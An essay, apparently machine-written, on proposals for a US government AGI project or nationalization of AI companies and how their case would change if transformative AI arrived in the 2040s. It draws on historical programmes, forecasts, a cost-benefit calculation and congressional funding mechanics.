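# Government AGI Projects and Nationalization if Transformative AI Arrives in the 2040s

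## What has been proposed, and what would a 2040s arrival mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, and since 2024 some officials, researchers and columnists have argued that the United States government should direct or own that effort. A national AGI project is a government-directed programme to build AGI, whether in public laboratories or through contractors. Proposals for one are usually modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Nationalization is a government taking ownership of private AI companies or their key assets. Those assets include model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and can be stolen by copying.

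Most of these proposals assume that AGI is a few years off. If it arrives in the 2040s, the government would have to sustain such a project through many elections, and arguments for a three-year project may not apply to one that lasts that long.

AGI is a level of ability, but the proposals are mostly about consequences, so this section uses two more terms. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Decisive capabilities are AI abilities that give whoever controls them a large military or economic advantage over everyone else. Transformative AI and decisive capabilities could arrive at different times from each other and from AGI. A company could have AGI for some years before the economy changed much, and a narrower system could be decisive on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives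 as examples of decisive capabilities a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure and a "transparent ocean" in which nuclear submarines can no longer hide. The paper uses "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and much of the debate is about that further stage.

### From contracts to ownership

Of the official proposals, the best known would put the least in government hands. The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, and all twelve members voted to approve the 2024 report. Under the proposal, Congress would authorize and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with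 leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the top grade in the system that makes suppliers fill defence orders ahead of others. These steps would make the government a very large customer, but would not require it to set up a public laboratory, merge companies or buy shares.

The Commission offered no specific funding plan, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out, and its recommendation sets no date. Its definition of AGI also combines two different standards. One is systems as good as people or better in all cognitive domains, and the other is systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first could come years before the second, and a Congress that renewed the funding every year would want to know which one it was paying for. In The Obsolete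 Newsletter, a freelance journalist called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

Soft nationalization is growing government control over AI companies that stay privately owned. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), a paper by the research group Convergence Analysis, gave the process this name and predicted that Washington would pursue it, but did not recommend it. The paper lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from light to heavy. Oversight ranges from monitoring and inspections to permanent government liaisons inside the laboratories, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Management ranges from official advisers to government-approved executives, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The government could also require approval before large training runs, decide which customers a company may serve, or move key teams into a federal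 agency.

Convergence thought outright government ownership unlikely. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion, and the big companies had closely integrated their AI laboratories with the rest of their business. Policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the American lead. In the discussion under *Soft Nationalization*, one reader objected that these obstacles apply in normal times, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get past them. The reply was that owning AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control, over weapons, hacking and China's access to the technology. The same exchange describes official involvement growing over two to five years, so this model, like the others, assumes a short timeline. It is easier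 to extend over a longer period, though, because it consists of many separate measures and doesn't depend on a single law or budget line.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected something closer to wartime mobilization. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030. He also expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

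He did not think this had to be literal nationalization. He compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested it might take the form of a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. The companies would keep their shareholders but lose most of their independence. He noted in a footnote that private companies would still have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

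Aschenbrenner's main claim was that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He called this claim descriptive, but he also argued for the project. He wrote that a start-up cannot keep its weights from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He also argued that rival laboratories would race through the dangerous period when they ought to slow down, and that only a government could manage the international crisis that would follow. He allowed that regulation might be appropriate "in worlds in which AI develops more slowly", a concession that becomes important if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s.

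According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of his technical forecasts that it examined had come true, gained support or were on track by 21 May 2026, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had loosened export controls. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or beyond, so he may still turn out to be right.

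Others advocate full public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports nationalization because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

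### Supporters and opponents

Leaders of AI and software companies have mixed feelings about nationalization. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mused in 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, but he did not endorse a plan. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* suggests that Altman may not think such a project likely, and quotes him in favour of a close partnership between governments and the companies. The head of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, took the blunter view that an industry that takes away white-collar jobs and also lets the military down should expect nationalization.

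The question became practical early in 2026, when the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, fell out with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. Cassel reports that officials suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic accept their terms. One journalist described the threat as a kind of soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the quarrel as the moment when a specialist question became a public one, and warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. The warning is fair, because a forced contract, a merged laboratory and a purchase of shares need different laws and have different opponents, and a new president could undo some of them much more easily than others.

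Supporters rely most on the security argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the strongest version of it, claiming that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, so private development amounts to handing China the technology. Aschenbrenner thought security was a nearly sufficient reason by itself. If the claim is true, the laboratories need a kind of protection that only a state can give. It would not follow that the state must also direct the research, since a government can impose guards, vetting and counter-intelligence on a private company.

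Other supporters have mostly adopted the Manhattan Project analogy rather than a specific plan. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the remark as one sign of how much nuclear comparisons now dominate AI policy, and argues that they misdirect it.

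The best-known objection is that rivals would sabotage the project. It comes from Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, none of whom is hostile to American power. They picture the Commission's project as a compound in the American desert, filled with requisitioned chips and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites could watch it and missiles could reach it. China would have reason to act before the project succeeded, because the United States might gain lasting dominance or might lose control of what it had built. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the sabotage to range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,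 and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

This is a serious objection to racing in the open, but it also applies to private projects. Satellites can see private data centres too, and the authors say that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". On their account, the declared bid for a monopoly provokes rivals, whoever owns the buildings. The danger also depends on timing, because a rival has little reason to bomb a programme that is ten years from success but a strong reason to bomb one that is ten months away. A long project would therefore be fairly safe in its early years and in most danger near the end, when everyone would have long known its location.

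Other papers oppose racing altogether. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call a race to superintelligence self-defeating, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests cooperation and deterrence as alternatives.

### Forecasts in December 2026

Most people close to the field do not now expect a long wait for transformative AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been among the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than a century. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI is also speeding up AI development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted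 for some 80 per cent of the acceleration.

That estimate surprised even the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for predicting early dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a chance of 35 to 65 per cent that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

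Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, and defends this view against sceptics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recent experience favours the early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they overestimated progress only slightly.

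Some well-informed people still expect a later date. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. In a debate with Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50 per cent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

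Their main disagreement is about a feedback loop. Even with a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data, better AI systems could find ways to use that stock more efficiently, which would yield still better systems, and so on. If the loop raised efficiency by many orders of magnitude before petering out, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this scenario much credence. He still expects systems in 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store and steer robots through simple chores at about human speed.

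Erdil's median of 2040 leaves even odds of a later date, so on his view an arrival in 2045 would be unremarkable. His earlier forecasts were later. In April 2025 he and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, told Patel that AGI was another three decades away. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives another of his earlier medians, 2055 to 2060, for the year when American economic growth would pass 5 per cent. These forecasts are for different milestones (full automation, AGI and fast growth), so the exact shift can't be calculated. It is clear enough, though, that a leading advocate of late dates has been bringing them forward, and anyone planning for the 2040s has to take that into account.

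### Three routes to the 2040s

But decisive AI could take until the 2040s, and the reason for the delay would determine what a government project did in the meantime.

Today's methods may lack a scientific insight that extra chips cannot replace. Erdil's older case for late dates rested on this possibility. AI had made slow progress in acting independently, in common sense and in routine physical work, and the long evolution of these abilities in animals suggested that they were deeply complex. AI agents have since weakened part of that argument, but some people who expect early dates still accept a narrower version. Patel has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful at work as a result. Kokotajlo grants that they learn inefficiently from data, but expects the problem to disappear once AI does the research. If it doesn't, progress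 will depend on a new idea, and Congress cannot legislate when someone will have it. A national project would then be funding basic science and could not yet use its engineering budget well.

Alternatively, researchers may know what to build but lack the chips, electricity or money. Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop support this possibility. If better software cannot make up for a limited stock of chips, progress depends on how fast industry can add chips and power stations and persuade investors to pay for them. A war over Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production, could slow this badly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Investors could also withdraw, which is the scenario Schneier and Sanders consider. A government would at least know what to buy in this case, and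 its project would resemble a public works programme.

The remaining possibility is that companies or governments deliberately delay building systems they could build. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their group's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a blueprint for that agreement. Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Mutual threats of sabotage might have a similar effect, and *Against racing to AGI* counts such deterrence as a slowdown on both sides. Under an agreed delay, a crash programme would make no sense and might break the agreement. A government project would have to guard what already existed, monitor rivals and stay ready in case the agreement collapsed. For anyone who accepts the early forecasts, deliberate delay is the most plausible way for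 the world to reach 2045 without decisive AI.

### The baseline case

To make plans easier to compare, the baseline case assumes that the United States begins a national AGI project in 2027 and that decisive capabilities arrive in 2045. The cause of the delay is left open, because a plan should not depend on one particular cause. The AI systems of 2026 already prove hard theorems and speed up research, and later ones would keep improving and earning money for their owners. But nobody has a large lead over everyone else before 2045, either because AI is not capable enough to provide one or because rivals have similar systems.

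The baseline case is meant to test plans, not to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Most of the forecasts above put its arrival before 2045. But if Congress founded a project in 2027, it would be acting before it knew which forecast was right, and the agency it created would still exist if Erdil's forecast proved correct.

A government project that ran from 2027 to 2045 would span five presidential elections, nine congressional elections and eighteen annual budgets. Since nobody may be elected president more than twice, at least four people would hold the office by the end of 2045, and each could appoint new people to run the project or ask Congress to end it. Aschenbrenner's timetable, from a project in 2027 or 2028 to superintelligence by 2030, spans one presidential election. The full-scale effort to build the atomic bomb, from December 1941 to August 1945, also spanned one, and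 the government kept it secret from most of Congress.

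## Why does the case for a national project depend on when AI arrives?

A national project can speed up AI only if a lack of money is holding the research back. The Manhattan Project had engineering problems to spend money on because physicists had already worked out roughly how a bomb would function. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when AGI research will reach a similar stage, which they call the runway. At that stage, the science is settled enough for a huge engineering effort to reach AGI within a few years. A project that begins then might bring AGI forward by a decade, but the same money spent much earlier could achieve very little.

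### What money can buy, and when

The argument starts from a problem's "surface area", Levin and Maas's term for how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical discoveries, each building on the one before, so hiring more scientists hardly helps. As the surface area grows, researchers can identify sub-problems and give them to separate teams, and extra money starts to speed up the work.

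Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as their example. At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. They argue that if the government had spent ten or even a hundred times that share on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nuclear fission was unknown until the end of 1938, so nobody in 1932 could have listed the tasks that physicists had identified for the project by 1942, such as separating isotopes and designing explosive lenses.

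Levin and Maas use "sprint" for a state programme that spends perhaps ten to a hundred times as much as existing projects. Its purpose is to do ten or more years of work in three and a half to eight years, the lengths of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. When they wrote, 0.4 per cent of GDP was about $80 billion a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the same share at about $122 billion today. It also puts NASA's peak share during Apollo at 0.8 per cent, twice Levin and Maas's figure. Big science without a rival to beat has been far cheaper. The Human Genome Project, for example, cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars.

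In 2020, Levin and Maas described three possibilities for AGI. They used "runway" to mean the stage at which existing methods would reach AGI given enough chips and data. Researchers may be approaching the runway but still need more basic science, which Levin and Maas thought most likely. Researchers may already be on it, in which case governments either had not noticed or were sprinting toward AGI in secret. Or there may be no runway, because AGI will come suddenly from one last discovery that costs almost nothing to apply to existing machines. A sprint would then have nothing to work on before the discovery and would be unnecessary afterwards. Levin and Maas thought this last possibility would be surprising, since the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the human genome and the large physics instruments all took large-scale engineering.

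### Was the runway open in 2026?

In 2020 Levin and Maas judged whether anyone had a convincing plan for AGI mainly by how companies and governments were behaving. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas reasoned that anyone with such a plan would have found a backer.

That evidence now points the other way. Hendrycks and colleagues already describe corporate spending on AI as several "AI Manhattan Projects", and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts the rapid growth in AI revenue first among the year's evidence. Levin and Maas also suggested watching for governments that suddenly become nationalistic about AI research. The Commission's proposal and the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic both fit that description.

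Levin and Maas's more technical signs are mostly favourable too. Progress depends heavily on chips and electricity, which money can buy, and rival companies are trying different approaches at once. Planners can also estimate how much computation a given budget would buy. Epoch AI calculates that $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a training run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's, about two years ahead of schedule. This is only half of what Levin and Maas wanted, because nobody knows how much computation AGI needs.

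A sprint also needs quick feedback, so that researchers can drop bad ideas early. They can get it in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but not in running a business. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviews some unusual attempts to measure AI on messier work, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

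The roadmap is the weakest sign. Nobody has published an agreed list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI. Many people in the field expect to automate AI research and let the AI find the remaining steps. That could succeed without the list Levin and Maas had in mind, so their scheme may not cover the route that forecasters now consider most likely.

On balance, the evidence of 2026 fits an open runway better than either alternative. It is not conclusive, because investors may be paying for products that would be profitable even if they fall well short of AGI. Levin and Maas defined a sprint as something effectively beyond the private sector's means, but companies have since reached that scale on their own, so a government that began now would be joining a sprint already under way.

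In the baseline case, decisive capabilities arrive only in 2045, so either the signs of 2026 are misleading or something delays progress. If today's methods lack a crucial idea, a sprint in 2027 would be premature, as an atomic bomb project would have been in 1932. Once found, the missing idea might need years of engineering, or it might work at once on existing machines. The second possibility seems more plausible than it did in 2020, because companies have since built enormous data centres that a new method could use. Either way, the government would do better to fund several unfashionable lines of research than to sprint. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that alternatives to the dominant approach stalled when they needed long institutional protection or were slow to show results. Public funding can give such projects time, and it could cost far less than $100 billion a year.

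If the obstacle is a shortage of chips, power or money, progress is possible but will take a long time. An early start makes the most sense in this case, particularly if private investors have pulled out and left behind skilled staff and half-finished data centres.

Under a deliberate delay, governments could reach AGI quickly by spending enough money but have agreed not to. Levin and Maas explain why such an agreement would be fragile. Cooperation is easy while every government believes that no amount of money would get it to AGI quickly. Once governments stop believing this, each can reason that its rivals could also get there quickly, and may start first out of fear, even if none of them wants to dominate the others.

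### Two programmes that began too early

Governments have misjudged how long advanced AI would take before. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began the Strategic Computing Initiative to build a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) put its cost over the next ten years at just over $1 billion.

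DARPA drew the plan as a pyramid. Better chips would go into new kinds of computer, which would run better AI software. That software would make three military applications possible: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system for managing battles. The software layer failed. It relied on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. According to *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second, while DARPA promised 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. The fast computers arrived, but the expert systems did not scale up to use them. They struggled with raw data such as camera images, and nobody found a practical way to write down that much specialist knowledge.

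Roland and Shiman focus much of their account on management. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, and conclude that it failed because its parts never connected. The review argues that the people in charge had little to do with the failure, since no manager could have made expert systems work in the 1980s. The programme's record supports the review, because speech recognition and language software met or beat their targets under the same changing leadership. Roland and Shiman's closing comparison with Apollo also supports it. Managers could plan the spacecraft because all its components existed or were within reach, whereas the components of machine intelligence still had to be invented. Levin and Maas cite the programme as a case of an agency wrongly believing it was on the runway.

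The initiative produced useful by-products. DARPA's money helped show that computers with thousands of processors could work and would sell. It also supported MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers email a chip design and get a working chip back within two months for a few hundred dollars. A logistics program called DART performed so well in the 1991 Gulf War that, by some accounts, it justified everything the initiative had spent on AI. The self-driving vehicles were slow and easily confused, but the review calls them direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, the competition that set off the later boom in driverless cars.

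The planners were much worse at guessing which neighbouring fields would matter. They left out computer networking until the late 1980s, and Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was meanwhile developing the World Wide Web with almost no funding. An early form of the approach behind today's leading AI systems, which modelled computers on the connections between brain cells, influenced the programme for a time and then faded from it.

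DARPA had used fear of Japan to help win Congress's support for Strategic Computing. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. These machines were supposed to work out what a user wanted and do it. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

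The engineering succeeded in a narrow sense. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, from ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes a prototype with about 1,000 processors that solved some problems dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who evaluated the project as it ended, agreed that ICOT had reached its technical goals but thought it had not shown its approach to be better than others. Shapiro thought this was partly because ICOT had developed the applications itself, in an artificial setting, instead of leaving that to people who needed them.

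In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Watkins reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report on the project's end. The technical path that had seemed wise in 1982 no longer matched the direction of the computer industry, and the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The newspaper observed that Japan's ability to stay the course, usually a strength, had become a liability. An eighteen-year project could face the same problem, because the steadiness it needs to survive politically could also tie it to the wrong technology.

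Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames the planning. Nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and ICOT's fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables seem to have left no room to change direction. ICOT says it planned each of three stages only after seeing the results of the previous one. Both accounts could be right if ICOT could change how it built logic machines but could not reconsider whether to build them.

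Some economists judge the project more kindly. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it achieved its purpose, which was basic research for the world's benefit. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, also finds that it spread knowledge, but doubts that later projects should copy it. Companies lent ICOT its researchers for three years at a time, and the researchers took their experience back to those companies. The New York Times estimated that the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks its main effect abroad was on how governments organised research.

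Both programmes were small, so their mistakes were affordable. Even after adjusting for inflation, one year of a $100 billion sprint would cost more than thirty times as much as all ten years of Strategic Computing.

### One project or several?

A country waiting for transformative AI still has to decide whether to merge its AI projects. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson weigh the arguments and conclude that centralization is probably net bad, though they are very uncertain. An eighteen-year wait, which they did not have in mind, affects their arguments in different ways.

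The case for merging rests largely on concerns about racing. A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. Pooling everyone's chips might also increase the American lead over China, and a bigger lead would give the project time to pause at the most dangerous point. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain would be large. Regulation could restrain competing companies, and competition can reward safety because rivals have reason to scrutinise one another's systems. China might also respond by merging its own projects, and a single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

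A long wait weakens the argument further. If AGI is two years away, Congress may have no time to write good rules, and a merger could be the quickest remedy. With eighteen years, Congress can pass a law and amend it if it fails. Pooling chips gives a one-off boost, so China would have until 2045 to close a lead gained that way in 2027. The same merger in the early 2040s would be much easier to justify.

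It is less clear whether a single project would improve information security. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target and might provoke more serious attacks earlier. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it could also have more people and buildings to protect. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, but names security as one of the main ways its conclusion might be wrong.

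The project would need security for as long as it lasts, but it would stop needing a merger to provide it, because the government would have years to impose standards on private laboratories and research could make strong protection cheaper. Secrets also lose value over time. A model stolen in 2028 would probably be obsolete well before 2045, so the tightest protection matters most near the end of the project.

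Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly that a merged project would concentrate power, and a long wait strengthens their case. The project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the government, which would add to the risk of a coup. Designers could write in safeguards, such as letting many private companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. But the managers of a monopoly can drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling good products to survive. Over eighteen years, the managers would have many more opportunities to drop the safeguards, and the outside experts who might have objected would have retired or joined the project.

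A long wait would at least give designers time to test safeguards before anything decisive depended on them. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen any safeguards they found convincing.

They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable and so should happen soon. Rising costs will reduce the number of AI companies, but as long as the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second company has a reason to stay in the market. The government could also require the leading company to sell rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models. If a merger can wait, the government can decide once it knows more, and a 2040s arrival gives it more time to learn.

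### The price of starting too early

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the date. Suppose that in 2027 the government can either begin a sprint at $100 billion a year or spend $5 billion a year on a small standby organisation that could expand quickly. Suppose also that a sprint turns out not to be much use until 2039, six years before it ends in 2045. Starting in 2027 would then cost $1.2 trillion before the money could do much good. Twelve years on standby would cost $60 billion, which is $1.14 trillion less.

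The government might still be right to start, because the runway may already be open. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, there is an 80 per cent chance of wasting $1.14 trillion, an expected loss of $912 billion. To make up for this, sprinting now must have a net value of $912 billion divided by 0.2, or about $4.6 trillion, if the runway is open. Net value means what the country gains by sprinting now instead of standing by, minus the extra cost. In general, if *p* is the chance that the runway is open, sprinting is worthwhile only if its net value with an open runway exceeds $1.14 trillion × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

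| Chance that the runway is already open | Net value needed if a mistaken sprint runs for twelve years | Net value needed if the government ends a mistaken sprint after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $21.7 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
| 10% | $10.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 20% | $4.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 50% | $1.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 80% | $0.3 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

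The 20 per cent is only an illustration, and it is low by 2026 standards. The lower rows apply to anyone who shares the early forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. Opinion also changes fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that in 2025 people were sceptical of early dates, but by early 2026 many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. *Situational Awareness* expected Washington to start debating an AGI Manhattan Project at about this time, so Congress could be making its decision when the estimates are least stable.

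The value of success is harder to estimate than the chance of it. A sprint costing about $4.6 trillion, or 15 per cent of a year's American output, might advance AI by only about two years, if Epoch AI's estimate is a guide. Someone who thinks China would otherwise reach decisive capabilities first could easily consider two years worth the price. Someone who expects the sprint to provoke sabotage, or to end in AI that nobody can control, may give success a negative value, in which case the sprint is not worthwhile however likely it is to succeed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts the goal of keeping authoritarian states from dominating through AI, but recommends that the project's leaders keep the option to abandon a fast race if they find compelling evidence that it cannot be run safely.

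Being able to stop early would also save money. If the government could recognise a mistake within three years and drop back to standby, the penalty would fall from $1.14 trillion to $285 billion (last column of the table). The two earlier programmes give little reason to expect a government to stop that quickly. DARPA had lowered its hopes for expert systems by 1987, but Strategic Computing continued to receive money until 1993. By then the agency had quietly turned to high-performance computing, and Congress never asked for a proper accounting. The Fifth Generation project ran its full ten years.

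Supporters of an early start can reply that the calculation treats the years before the runway as pure waste and the opening date as fixed, and neither assumption is quite true. Early work trains people and builds institutions, and both older programmes left useful skills and tools behind. Basic research also enlarges a problem's surface area, so a project that began in 2027 might open the runway in 2035 instead of 2039. If the early years produced benefits worth $500 billion, the net value the formula requires at a 20 per cent chance would fall from $4.6 trillion to about $2.6 trillion.

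This is a good argument for spending something early, but a much weaker one for spending $100 billion a year. On Levin and Maas's account, extra money does least in the years before the runway, because progress then depends on a few discoveries that must come in order. Strategic Computing produced its by-products on about $100 million a year. A standby programme at $5 billion a year could pay for chip services, training and a range of unfashionable research many times over, so the other $95 billion would be justified only if it achieved something the first $5 billion could not. A large early programme might also delay the runway if it drew most of the field into one approach, as would have happened if the rest of computer science had followed DARPA into expert systems.

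## Could a government project keep its funding through five presidential elections?

A sprint at $100 billion a year and a standby organisation at $5 billion a year could both lose their funding, because Congress normally provides money one year at a time. Either would need eighteen budgets in a row to get from 2027 to 2045. Many of the people who voted for the first budget would have left office before the vote on the last one.

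### How Congress pays for a project

A federal programme usually needs two kinds of law. An authorization creates the programme, defines its purpose and often limits its spending, but provides no money. An appropriation, normally passed each year, lets an agency spend money, and the Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out anything without one. The energy and water bill that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent to the full House in May is typical in providing money "for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027". Congress often lets agencies carry unspent research money into later years, but it decides each year how much to add.

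An authorization of $100 billion a year until 2045 would therefore not guarantee the funding. Every Congress has the same power to make law as the one before it, so a later one could repeal the authorization or leave the project out of that year's spending bill. Contracts offer some protection, since a government that ends one early usually owes the contractor for work done and for the cost of closing down. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Commission recommended, like other ways of committing money over several years, would make cancellation more expensive but would not rule it out.

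If Congress has not finished its spending bills when the fiscal year starts on 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's rate for a few weeks or months. Without one, funding lapses and much of the government shuts down. Congress is usually late, and has finished all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the mid-1970s. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), the president signed the Department of Energy's 2026 budget on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

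Continuing resolutions do the most harm to a project that is supposed to grow. Suppose an AGI project has $50 billion in its first year and expects $100 billion in its second. If a continuing resolution covers the first half of the second year, the project gets $25 billion for those six months instead of $50 billion, and it usually can't start new activities. Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies, but programs compete for them. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House's list of anomalies for December 2026 included missile defence and fighting wildfires.

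Presidents can also weaken a programme that Congress has funded. A 1974 law limits their power to withhold appropriated money, but presidents and Congress still fight over it. FAS's *Gil on the Hill*, a science policy newsletter, describes a report in which Democrats on the House Science Committee accuse NASA of making cuts in 2025 that the president had proposed but Congress had not approved. Scientific American reports that lawmakers questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about delays to nearly $1 billion in grants from the National Science Foundation.

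Congress can also protect research from a president. In January 2026 the House passed bipartisan bills that rejected the deep cuts to science in the president's budget request, as Zhang (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics. But a large project also needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree on its funding every year, and the administration to spend that money as Congress intended.

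### The odds of lasting until 2045

If a project has the same probability *p* of being cancelled each year, independently of other years, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk of cancellation | Chance of surviving 3 years | Chance of surviving 18 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 97% | 83% |
| 2% | 94% | 70% |
| 5% | 86% | 40% |
| 10% | 73% | 15% |

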